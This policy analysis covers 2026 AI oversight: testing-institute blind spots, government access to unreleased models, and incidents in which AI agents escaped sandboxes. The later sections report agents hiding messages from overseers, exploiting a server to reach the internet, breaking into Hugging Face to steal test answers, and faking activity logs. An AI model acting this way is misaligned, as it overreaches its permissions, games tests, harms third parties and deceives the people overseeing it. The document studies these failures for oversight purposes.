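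The exercise also showed that testers could share blind spots if they use AI models to judge whether an agent behaved safely. Two such judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and for most languages they were more lenient than the humans. Institutes with few staff will be tempted to rely on automated judges. If they all use the same one, or several that are lenient in the same way, each institute will seem to confirm the others' mistakes.

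The other was faulty equipment. In the hacking tests, the models ran into faults in the virtual computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but UK AISI acknowledges that the faults may have lowered the scores. Any other institute that used the same benchmark and faulty computers could have underestimated a model in the same way, and the institutes' agreement would have made a wrong result look more reliable.

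The summary and the full report also differ on the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. In UK AISI's summary, Model F got worse at higher temperatures and Model E was largely unaffected. Seah and colleagues report that Model E got worse above a certain temperature and that Model F was less sensitive. Different institutes did different parts of the analysis, which may explain the mismatch. An overseer that received only the summary could have chosen the wrong settings for its own tests.

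The network wants its members to develop common best practices. Common practices make it easier to tell whether two institutes really disagree, and they save a small institute from repeating errors others have already corrected. But they make shared blind spots more likely. The third exercise suggests a reasonable compromise, in which institutes run a small set of common tests to check their equipment and spend the rest of their time on tests that differ from each other's.

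### Counting the faults that both testers find

The published results do not show which column of the first table is closer to the truth for AI testing. The 2024 hacking tests used different tasks, and neither developer's 2025 account gives the number of weaknesses that both institutes found. That number would also allow an estimate of how many weaknesses both missed.

Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many fish in a later catch are marked. Suppose CAISI finds 12 weaknesses in a safeguard and UK AISI finds 10, with six on both lists. UK AISI has found half of the weaknesses CAISI found, which suggests that it finds about half of all weaknesses. The total would then be about 20. The two institutes have found 16 between them, so about four would remain undiscovered.

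This works only if the testers are independent. In the earlier example with 25 invisible faults, each tester finds 60 faults on average and 48 appear on both lists. The estimate would be 75, which leaves out the 25 invisible faults. To detect a shared blind spot, the institutes would need a tester with very different methods, or a model in which somebody had planted faults without telling them. Planted faults would only show whether the testers can find the kinds of faults somebody thought to plant.

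The institutes would also have to test the same version of the model separately before comparing their lists, so the developer would have to give both access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, UK AISI did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. It could still look for faults afterwards, but Anthropic could no longer fix them before launch.

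## Which governments got access to new models in 2026, and what they passed on

A second institute can check the first one's findings before a model is released only if the developer gives it access too. The British institute, the European Commission and ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) spent much of 2026 seeking access to models that American developers were free to withhold, and a body that had tested one model early had no guarantee of getting the next.

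### April and May: Mythos and the first offers

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it gave the model to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations that it did not name. UK AISI also tested it and quickly published an assessment. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contact with Anthropic, and only the German agency, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to the company. The BSI had learned something about how the model worked but had not been able to test it. ENISA would not comment. The AI Office was in contact with Anthropic under the EU's code of practice, but the Commission did not say whether they had discussed Mythos.

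Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, blamed the limits of the law. Anthropic had not put Mythos on the European market, so the duties that come with a release did not yet apply, though the Commission's guidelines count some internal use as a release, for example when a company needs the model to provide a service in the EU. The Decoder gives more weight to technical expertise. UK AISI had already tested at least 16 models, while the AI Office had been struggling to fill senior posts, so Anthropic had no counterpart in the EU at the same technical level.

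In Washington, CAISI signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that they cover research and testing both before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had held similar agreements since 2024, and Tom's Hardware reported that they renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Anthropic did so during a dispute with the government. In March the Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk because it would not loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still running. The day before CAISI announced the agreements, the press reported that the White House was considering compulsory reviews, which may have made voluntary ones more attractive to developers.

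The Commission also received an offer that month. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, could not yet say whether ENISA, the AI Office or another part of the Commission would receive it. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos but still had no access to it. Regnier avoided a question about whether the Commission had asked for the model. He also gave no details of how the EU would protect such a model from theft, which a developer would presumably want to know before sharing software that is good at breaking into networks.

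### June to October: Washington decides who goes first

Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May. The two sides then spent months arguing over the type and extent of that access, as Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported. Meanwhile, the White House restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, another powerful Anthropic model. It later eased the restrictions, but foreign institutions still did not know whether they could get access to Mythos.

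On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners nine days earlier, but ENISA did not get it. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, released at the start of the month.

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not receive Mythos 5.1. Its director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

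A possible reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Mint, relaying the story, attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president. An unnamed senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and described this as "our policy with every new frontier model".

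A reasonable argument for such a policy is that if a model can find unknown flaws in software that American agencies use, sharing it early makes those flaws more likely to leak before anyone has repaired them. But British hospitals and ministries use much of the same software, and they also want to repair it before the model's release.

The first government to test a model can also end up being the only one to test it before release. The executive order of June 2026 allows the American government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 April. If American agencies take the full 30 days, UK AISI has one day left. The developer could delay the release, but it would lose sales to competitors in the meantime.

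The request seems to have had no legal force, since the June order does not let the government require a licence. It also left allies unsure of their status. The Federation of American Scientists complains that the government has published no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so applicants can't tell whether they qualify.

It is less certain that the request caused British officials to lose access to Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the request led Anthropic to keep the model from British officials. Mint reports only that the company appeared to have complied. British officials had earlier told the Financial Times of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, which would make withholding the model at least partly Anthropic's own decision. Neither developer publicly confirmed anything.

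On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed its position. Developers could again give British testers early access without getting into trouble with the US government, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). LBC credits the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. If the request also covered Mythos 5.1, it was in force by the beginning of September, and the interruption lasted more than twice as long.

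### What decided access

UK AISI got access to the first Mythos model in April but not to Mythos 5.1 in September. It presumably knew as much about testing in September as it had in April, and it had no legal powers in either month. Technical skill may therefore help a foreign tester get access, but it can't be enough to keep it. CAISI had agreements with all five major American developers despite a much smaller budget than UK AISI's, which also suggests that access depends on more than skill.

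In May, the European Commission's access to new models depended heavily on the developer. OpenAI offered it a model unprompted, while Anthropic offered meetings, although the Commission had the same staff and legal powers in both cases. The models differed, and Anthropic may have thought Mythos more dangerous to share, but that judgement was also the company's to make.

Legal power had less influence than one might expect, but 2026 was not a fair test because the Commission could not use its full investigative powers over general-purpose models until August. ENISA received Mythos 5 about a month later, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic gave way under pressure, since Anthropic had made its offer in May and the powers belong to the Commission, not ENISA. The law also has a gap before release, when oversight matters most. As Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*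 explains, the AI Act generally exempts research, development and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. An overseer may therefore have to wait for the release before it can insist on anything.

The AI Office did get written answers by using its powers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office asked the largest developers how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models after release, and that it was still analysing their answers in November. UK AISI could not have demanded those answers. But the AI Office could not have learned what Mythos could do to a bank's network by reading a description of someone else's tests.

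The most likely explanation is that developers chose their testers within limits set by the American government. Being American made a body's access much more secure, though skill made foreign bodies more attractive to developers. This explanation rests on only a few models, and much of the press reporting came from anonymous officials. A British law compelling developers to share models might also change who gets access. Even then, a British demand could conflict with an American request, and the developer's offices and most of its staff would still be in the United States.

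### More overseers, one permission

Supporters of distributed oversight expect several bodies to be harder to shut out than one. Suppose five foreign institutes each have an 80% chance of getting access to a new model before release. If their chances are independent, the chance that all five are shut out is about 1 in 3,000 (0.2 to the fifth power). If a single official in Washington decides for all of them, that chance is 20%, and adding more institutes would not reduce it.

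In September 2026, Britain and the EU had separate testers, with separate budgets and legal systems, but neither had access to Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.1. In April, many of the EU's national agencies had taken an interest in Mythos, but none had tested it. Having more overseers added knowledge only when at least two of them had access to the same model, as with GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI examined before release and ENISA examined afterwards.

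Any government can get open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. ENISA has reportedly been testing Chinese ones on computers with no internet connection. Webtekno's *AB Siber Ajansı'nın Çinli Yapay Zekâ Modellerini Gizlice Test Ettiği Ortaya Çıktı* says that the agency's director, Juhan Lepassaar, confirmed the tests but did not disclose which models they covered or how the agency ran them. Any government with enough specialists and computing power could do the same, and neither China nor the United States could easily stop it. For these models, another competent overseer should add knowledge, as the theory predicts. But if the methods stay secret, other governments can't check the results or avoid repeating the work.

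Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI should rely less on early access. They would like it to help private testing companies become trusted suppliers, and to research subjects such as how to trace an AI agent's actions. This would protect the institute from another dispute with Washington. But if it also moved staff away from testing unreleased models, there would be fewer second opinions on those models at a time when American agencies have become less open about their own findings.

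### From testers to defenders

Test results help prevent attacks only when they reach the people who look after the networks. The British government has the most direct publicly visible way of passing them on. On 1 December, UK AISI published its tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, run with the models' safeguards switched off. Both models broke into a well-defended simulated company network. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, had helped review the network's design. It published its own advice alongside the results, telling British organisations to review their risk assessments, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports.

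The NCSC could explain the results well because it knew how the test worked. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned readers not to conclude that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The simulated company had no security staff to notice the attack. UK AISI also disclosed that a wrongly configured router had given the models a better starting position than it intended. Foreign agencies could allow for both facts if they read the report, but the headline result alone would have badly misled them.

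The published results also left a gap for other governments, because UK AISI had tested only OpenAI's models in this way. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that UK AISI plans to test other companies' models too. Until it does, defenders at the Canadian government and the European Commission, both of which had recently suffered AI-assisted attacks, can't tell whether the danger comes from one developer's models or from all the leading ones.

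The United States has a formal body for passing on such knowledge, an interagency taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI's predecessor set up in November 2024. It brought in experts from the departments of defence, energy, homeland security and health so that, for example, a specialist in nuclear materials could help design a test and interpret the answers. A seat on the taskforce evidently does not entitle an agency to the model itself. The agency that defends critical infrastructure is part of the homeland security department, yet it still lacked Mythos weeks after other users had it.

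CAISI, now abbreviated CAISSI, has also developed tests with private companies, and these show why governments cannot pass on everything they know. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions written with Scale AI. The questions have both harmless and dangerous uses, and they measure how much a model would help a novice. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that a test like this is reliable only if the models have never seen the questions. If CAISI shared all 600 with other governments, a leak from any one of them could make the test unreliable for everyone.

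The EU has a different problem because it divides the relevant jobs between ENISA, which has experts in network defence, and the AI Office, which can demand changes from a developer. If an agreement with a developer allowed only ENISA's staff to see the test results, the Office might never learn that changes were needed.

### Three tiers of information

Sharing between countries is harder, since the recipient may be a rival as well as an ally. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, suggested how the British and American institutes could decide what to share with the rest of the international network. An institute would first ask whether sharing would build trust, help other institutes become more capable or bring their views of the risks closer together. It would then ask whether the information was commercially sensitive, and whether a leak could help someone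 build a more powerful model or threaten national security. The answers would determine which of three tiers each kind of information belonged in.

| Tier | What belongs in it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Lessons about running an institute; standards for testing and managing risk; testing software; definitions of an AI incident | Share with the whole network by default |
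| "Gray Area" | Unfinished research; forecasts of what models will be able to do; detailed test methods; test results shared after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Test results shared before release; access to unreleased models; detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers; trained models and other trade secrets | Keep from the network for now, but perhaps share with particular allies |

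A finding from before release therefore stays in the most restricted tier until the developer releases the model, then drops to the middle one. Thurnherr gives two reasons for the early secrecy. A leak could tell competitors what a developer's next product can do, and a company that feared this might stop giving its models to an institute that has no power to demand them. A leak could also help a rival state catch up, because evaluation results show which lines of research are succeeding.

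These are good reasons, but they mean other governments hear about a danger too late to prepare. Suppose UK AISI discovers four weeks before a release that a model can break into software used by hospitals across Europe. It tells the developer, which adds safeguards. The Spanish health service learns of the danger on the day of the release, when anyone who can get around the safeguards may already be using the model. A warning that named the software but not the model might solve much of this problem. Thurnherr thinks her broad categories need splitting in this way, since a less detailed version of a sensitive report could be safe to share.

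She also warns against sharing so much that the institutes all do the same research, which would leave them with the same blind spots. An institute that shares its plans widely may also find it harder to change them later.

The proposal treats Britain and the United States as the two countries with privileged access. That made sense in early 2025, when both countries' institutes tested leading models before release. Eighteen months later, an American official applied much the same reasoning to Britain, treating access to an unreleased model as something the United States should keep to itself at first. Thurnherr expected such advantages to be temporary and wanted governments to revise the framework often. She also pointed out that if the institutes gained legal powers, they would depend less on developers' goodwill and could share more.

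### The network and agreements between allies

The international network of institutes mostly exchanges information that Thurnherr puts in the lowest tier. When its members first met in November 2024, they agreed to share research, technical tools, results of their own evaluations and ways of interpreting tests "as appropriate", which lets each member withhold whatever it likes. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fairly describes their joint exercises, which have taught members more about testing than about particular unreleased models.

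Of what governments passed on, tools have spread furthest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes, and independent testers in the United States, use Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running evaluations. A small country can adopt it without building its own, and institutes that use it can compare results more easily. They don't need a developer's approval to share the software, because it contains nothing about anyone's model. A fault in Inspect could affect all its users, but because the code is public, any of them can find and repair it.

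Pairs of allies are more likely to exchange the more sensitive material. On 13 October, two days after the Telegraph's report of the American reversal, Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 AI partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges about what frontier models can do, the risks they create and how to test them. The two countries will send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance they share with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. These channels already have secrecy rules and security-cleared staff, which should reduce the risk of leaks.

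The two governments are only "exploring" joint evaluations and staff exchanges, and the agreement does not guarantee Canada access to any models. If UK AISI has tested a model under an agreement with the developer, Canada may learn no more than the developer allows. EU countries are outside the Five Eyes, so an Irish or Polish agency would have to rely on published reports, on ENISA or on its own arrangement with London.

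Britain hopes to go further when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. LBC reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants one set of global principles and standards for frontier AI, but President Trump has said he will resist attempts to rein in the technology.

### What scientific panels can know without the models

Two international groups of scientists try to tell all governments what the evidence on AI shows. About 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio write the International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025. The UN General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI later that year. Both groups review existing research but don't run their own testing programmes, and neither can make a developer hand over a model.

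Reviewers can still discover things that no single tester knows. If one institute reports that models have become much better at hacking and another finds little change, a reviewer can compare their tasks and may see why the results differ. A reviewer can also notice that five reassuring studies all used the same old benchmark. For a government without model testers, a reviewer's careful summary may be more useful than a technical report from London that its staff can't interpret.

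But reviewers see only what others publish. In September, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, and CAISI had stopped releasing its reports. A panel describing the model that month would have had to rely on Anthropic and on whatever its American partners chose to publish. It could not have known whether an unpublished government test contradicted them. A US decision about who may test a model therefore also affects what a UN panel can tell other governments, such as Kenya's, a year later.

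Bengio objected to this dependence in April. He told Politico that companies, rather than regulators, were deciding how to handle the risks of Mythos, and he wanted ways for governments or other outsiders to review such models. His own report could benefit without direct access to any model. After a release, the institutes could tell reviewers in confidence how many dangerous abilities they had tested for, how many they had found and how much time they had been given for testing. This information would fall in the middle tier of Thurnherr's scheme, so each institute would have to weigh the benefit of sharing it against the developer's objections.

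## How authorities learned of the AI agent incidents of 2026

A government that cannot test a model before release may still hope to hear quickly if the model does something dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during internal tests. Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations. An overseer without access to the developers' logs could learn of the break-ins only from a developer, a victim or the press.

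### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

Most of the dates in the best-documented case come from OpenAI's technical report. In May, agents in training discovered that they could leave one another messages on an internal server that supplied them with software. By 26 May, some had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed around the same time. A monitoring tool raised another alarm on 27 June, during a test of hacking ability, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

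On 5 July, after the server crashed, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff took the server offline and added restrictions. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help from OpenAI. It wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had told law enforcement agencies. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

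On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, including two that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these warnings could have prompted an earlier response. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting the environment they worked in.

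On 16 July, law enforcement agencies knew of a victim but not the attacker, while OpenAI knew that its agents had recently escaped but not that they had attacked anyone. Supporters of one main overseer expect a single file to help in situations like this. However, OpenAI could read both Hugging Face's announcement and its own records, and still took four days to connect them. The leaders of its incident response had not understood how important the agents' messages were. An authority looking for a culprit might have been quicker, because it would have had a reason to ask which developers had recently lost control of an agent.

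### Who discovered each incident

According to Hardwareluxx, the Hugging Face attack apparently prompted Anthropic to check more than 140,000 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The test environments should have been closed off, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The earliest case dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months.

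On 31 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement, European Commission officials told reporters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes the officials but does not say when the companies informed them. OpenAI announced its role only a day after discovering it, so if the officials were right, it must have told them within that day. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

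The press revealed a third incident. In September, Reuters connected OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

| | Hugging Face | Three organisations | German website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Event | 11–13 July, after escapes in May and early July | April onwards | May |
| Developer's discovery | 20 July, after earlier warnings | Late July | Mission Local gives no date |
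| First known notice to an authority | By 16 July, from Hugging Face to law enforcement | By 30 July, from Anthropic to the Commission | Mission Local mentions none |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July by Anthropic | September by Reuters |

OpenAI may have told an authority other than the Commission early on. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED's account of the statement does not name the bodies or give dates.

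A victim discovered the first incident, a developer discovered the second, and reporters made the third public. No overseer appears to have found any of them first. Testing institutes examine the models that developers give them and do not monitor the developers' own networks, so ten more such institutes would probably have missed the break-ins too. To detect them, an outsider would have needed access to OpenAI's monitoring alerts in May or June and someone with the time to read them.

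Authorities also had reason to share warnings across borders. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) lists access to an Australian Medicare portal, as well as the German website, among the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. A government that heard of an agent attacking a website in May could have warned others to look for similar traffic, even without knowing which company was responsible.

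It is unclear how many incidents remain undiscovered. KQED pointed out in July that other developers' silence did not mean they had had no incidents. Within days, Meta disclosed a similar escape, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. By November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) referred to dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

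### Why California did not require a report

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and California had the first state law requiring developers to report serious AI incidents. But Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. A spokesperson for the office said the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

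OpenAI could still have filed a report voluntarily without the public finding out. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center offers developers a confidential channel for incident reports, and the law as reproduced by Counsel Stack exempts those reports from public-records requests. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

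In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined whether the laws of California, New York and Illinois covered the attack. All three laws define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

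Each part of this definition leaves room for argument. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The hacking test was an evaluation, but its purpose was to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought the catastrophic-risk condition was the hardest to meet, because the attack had injured nobody and caused limited financial damage.

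Some of the missing evidence appeared on 26 August, sixteen days after Snow's testimony. An outside review found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to establish. In a report published the same day, OpenAI called the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape". An official could cite that as a sign of greater catastrophic risk, though stealing test answers is far less serious than causing mass casualties.

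Under the law, developers don't have to send a report until they have settled these questions, even though the report is meant to give the state the facts it needs to settle them. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report whenever an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. An unexpected attack on another company would qualify even if nobody could yet tell whether the agents had been deceptive.

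State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the California law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. That bill would have required annual outside audits, among other things. An audit might have led OpenAI to improve its monitoring, but an auditor who came once a year could easily have missed warnings that first appeared within eight weeks of the attack.

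### An outside review on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. The two groups published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the shared messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own logs, which recorded only what reached its systems.

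The reviewers could examine only part of what had happened. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked them to review events from 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the escapes in May. At OpenAI's request, the reviewers also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how well it had responded.

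The public therefore had an independent account of the agents but had to rely on OpenAI to describe the company's own conduct. OpenAI was fairly candid about the June alert and other mistakes, although no law had forced it to publish them. But its report leaves unclear what senior managers knew at the time. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what the company had known, and when, remained an open question. Answering it would probably require internal messages and interviews with staff, which a public authority with legal powers could demand.

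### Several authorities ask for documents

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the attack. Members of the US Congress also asked OpenAI for key records but had received little by early September, according to Mission Local.

The AI Office had stronger means of getting answers. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, the Office had decided that the documents the two companies shared voluntarily were insufficient. Its requests for information covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of how people use models.

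These letters are probably the formal requests that Mondaq dates to 29 August. The subjects match, though the Commission did not name the recipients. If so, the AI Office sent them three days after OpenAI and its reviewers published their findings. It had probably been preparing its questions already, because it had known about the incidents since July. Hardwareluxx notes that the Commission has not disclosed whether the letters were simple requests or formal decisions, which carry more legal force.

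The questions seem to concern the companies' general practices more than the events of one week in July. The AI Office could use the answers to learn whether the same weaknesses exist at more than one developer, which METR and Redwood could not learn from reviewing a single incident. The answers would add little to the public record unless the Office published them. At the time of the Euronews report, the Office had not concluded that either company had broken the law.

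Members of the AI Office's scientific panel met Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, in early October. They warned her that leading developers were building more powerful models without adequate security, and that many incidents might be going unreported. This was an informed judgement, but it didn't identify which incidents the Office had missed.

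The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands on 14 October for documents about safety incidents. These documents could show who saw the June alert and why the test continued. Separately, a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the attack broke California's computer-crime law. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit.

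Much of this work must overlap. The FTC, Bonta and the AI Office all began with incidents that the companies had already disclosed, and would want many of the same logs and internal messages. OpenAI's lawyers may have to prepare the same records several times, under different rules about what they can withhold. But the authorities have different reasons for asking. Bonta might focus on whether OpenAI broke state law, the FTC on promises the company made to consumers, and the AI Office on whether OpenAI's monitoring still has the same weaknesses.

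To compare the answers, the authorities would need permission to share them. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed suitable agreements. Such an agreement could allow the AI Office and the FTC to check whether OpenAI had given them the same account of the June alert.

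### Whether the AI Act covers an escaped test

The AI Office's investigation also depends on the extent of its legal powers. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed whether the AI Act, which exempts testing, applied to these incidents at all. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as in service because it had escaped from a test.

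An unnamed Commission official partly agreed with him, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could enforce it if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The attack affected some of Hugging Face's customers in the EU.

If the Commission is right, the AI Office can investigate some escapes, but only after they have affected the EU. That interpretation would not help the office discover the warnings in May and June, when the agents' activity was mostly inside OpenAI's systems. The interpretation might also exclude an attack on an American company without European customers, even if it revealed the same weakness in the model or the developer's security.

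The AI Office may not need to win this argument to get useful answers, because its questions also concern models already on sale in the EU, which the Act clearly covers. The dispute would matter more if the Office demanded the logs of the hacking test or tried to fine OpenAI for the escape.

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper argued in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the Act probably covers internal deployment in many cases. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use". They read the exemption for testing as covering only work that comes before any deployment, internal or external. They also argued that a separate exemption for scientific research should not cover a system that speeds up the development of commercial models.

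Models raise a further difficulty because the article that defines the Act's scope mentions only placing a model on the market, not putting it into service. Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act. Under it, a developer who builds a model into a system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Companies usually connect an internal model to tools, code and other systems before staff can use it, so most models in regular internal use would count as placed on the market, although no court has tested this reading.

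This argument fits an agent that writes code for OpenAI's engineers much better than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment, as distinct from development, as the use of a working system for real tasks. OpenAI was still measuring what its agents could do, and the model that did most of the work was a research prototype. Kwon and Casper also write about systems deployed inside the EU, whereas the big American developers may run their internal systems elsewhere. Supporters of the Commission's position therefore have to rely mainly on the effects of the escape, not on the claim that OpenAI had put the prototype into service.

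### What overseers cannot see inside a developer

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the oversight of internal models, including unclear scope. California and New York avoid part of the European problem by explicitly mentioning internal use. But some of their rules apply when a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, and neither state defines that word. A developer could let a few engineers use a model, then gradually give it more work, without anyone deciding that its use had become extensive.

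The second gap arises because internal models can change faster than overseers receive reports about them. Suppose a developer assesses a model in January, then trains it further and gives it new tools throughout February. No single change may seem important enough to report, but by March the model might be able to do much more than the assessment suggests, and even a quarterly summary would describe an earlier version.

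Part of the OpenAI prototype's training took place while agents were leaving one another messages on the server. In July, after OpenAI had blocked the known ways of misusing the server, agents running on the prototype found a new way to leave messages there. An overseer would have learned nothing about this habit from an assessment made before May. A summary at the end of June might have mentioned it, but only if its writers had understood the alert of 27 June better than the staff on call did.

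The third gap is that overseers often don't know what to ask for, since a model used only inside a company may leave no signs outside it. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which an authority needs information to show that it has jurisdiction over a model, but can't compel that information until it has shown jurisdiction. A bill in Congress would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), but the department would still have to know which developer to ask.

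Hugging Face gave authorities the missing information by announcing that it was a victim. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems in early July and again on 19 July. If they had gone no further, nobody outside the company would have noticed. Breaches that stay inside a company may be the most useful to report, because they show that safeguards are failing before anyone else is harmed.

Regular disclosures could tell overseers how a developer expects to handle such a case. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers state which worrying behaviours they monitor, how they plan to respond, and whether their models work for minutes, hours or days without human direction. If OpenAI had been required to tell an overseer what would make it stop a test, the staff on call on 27 June might have had a clear rule to follow. The overseer would still need to see some alerts to know whether staff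 followed it.

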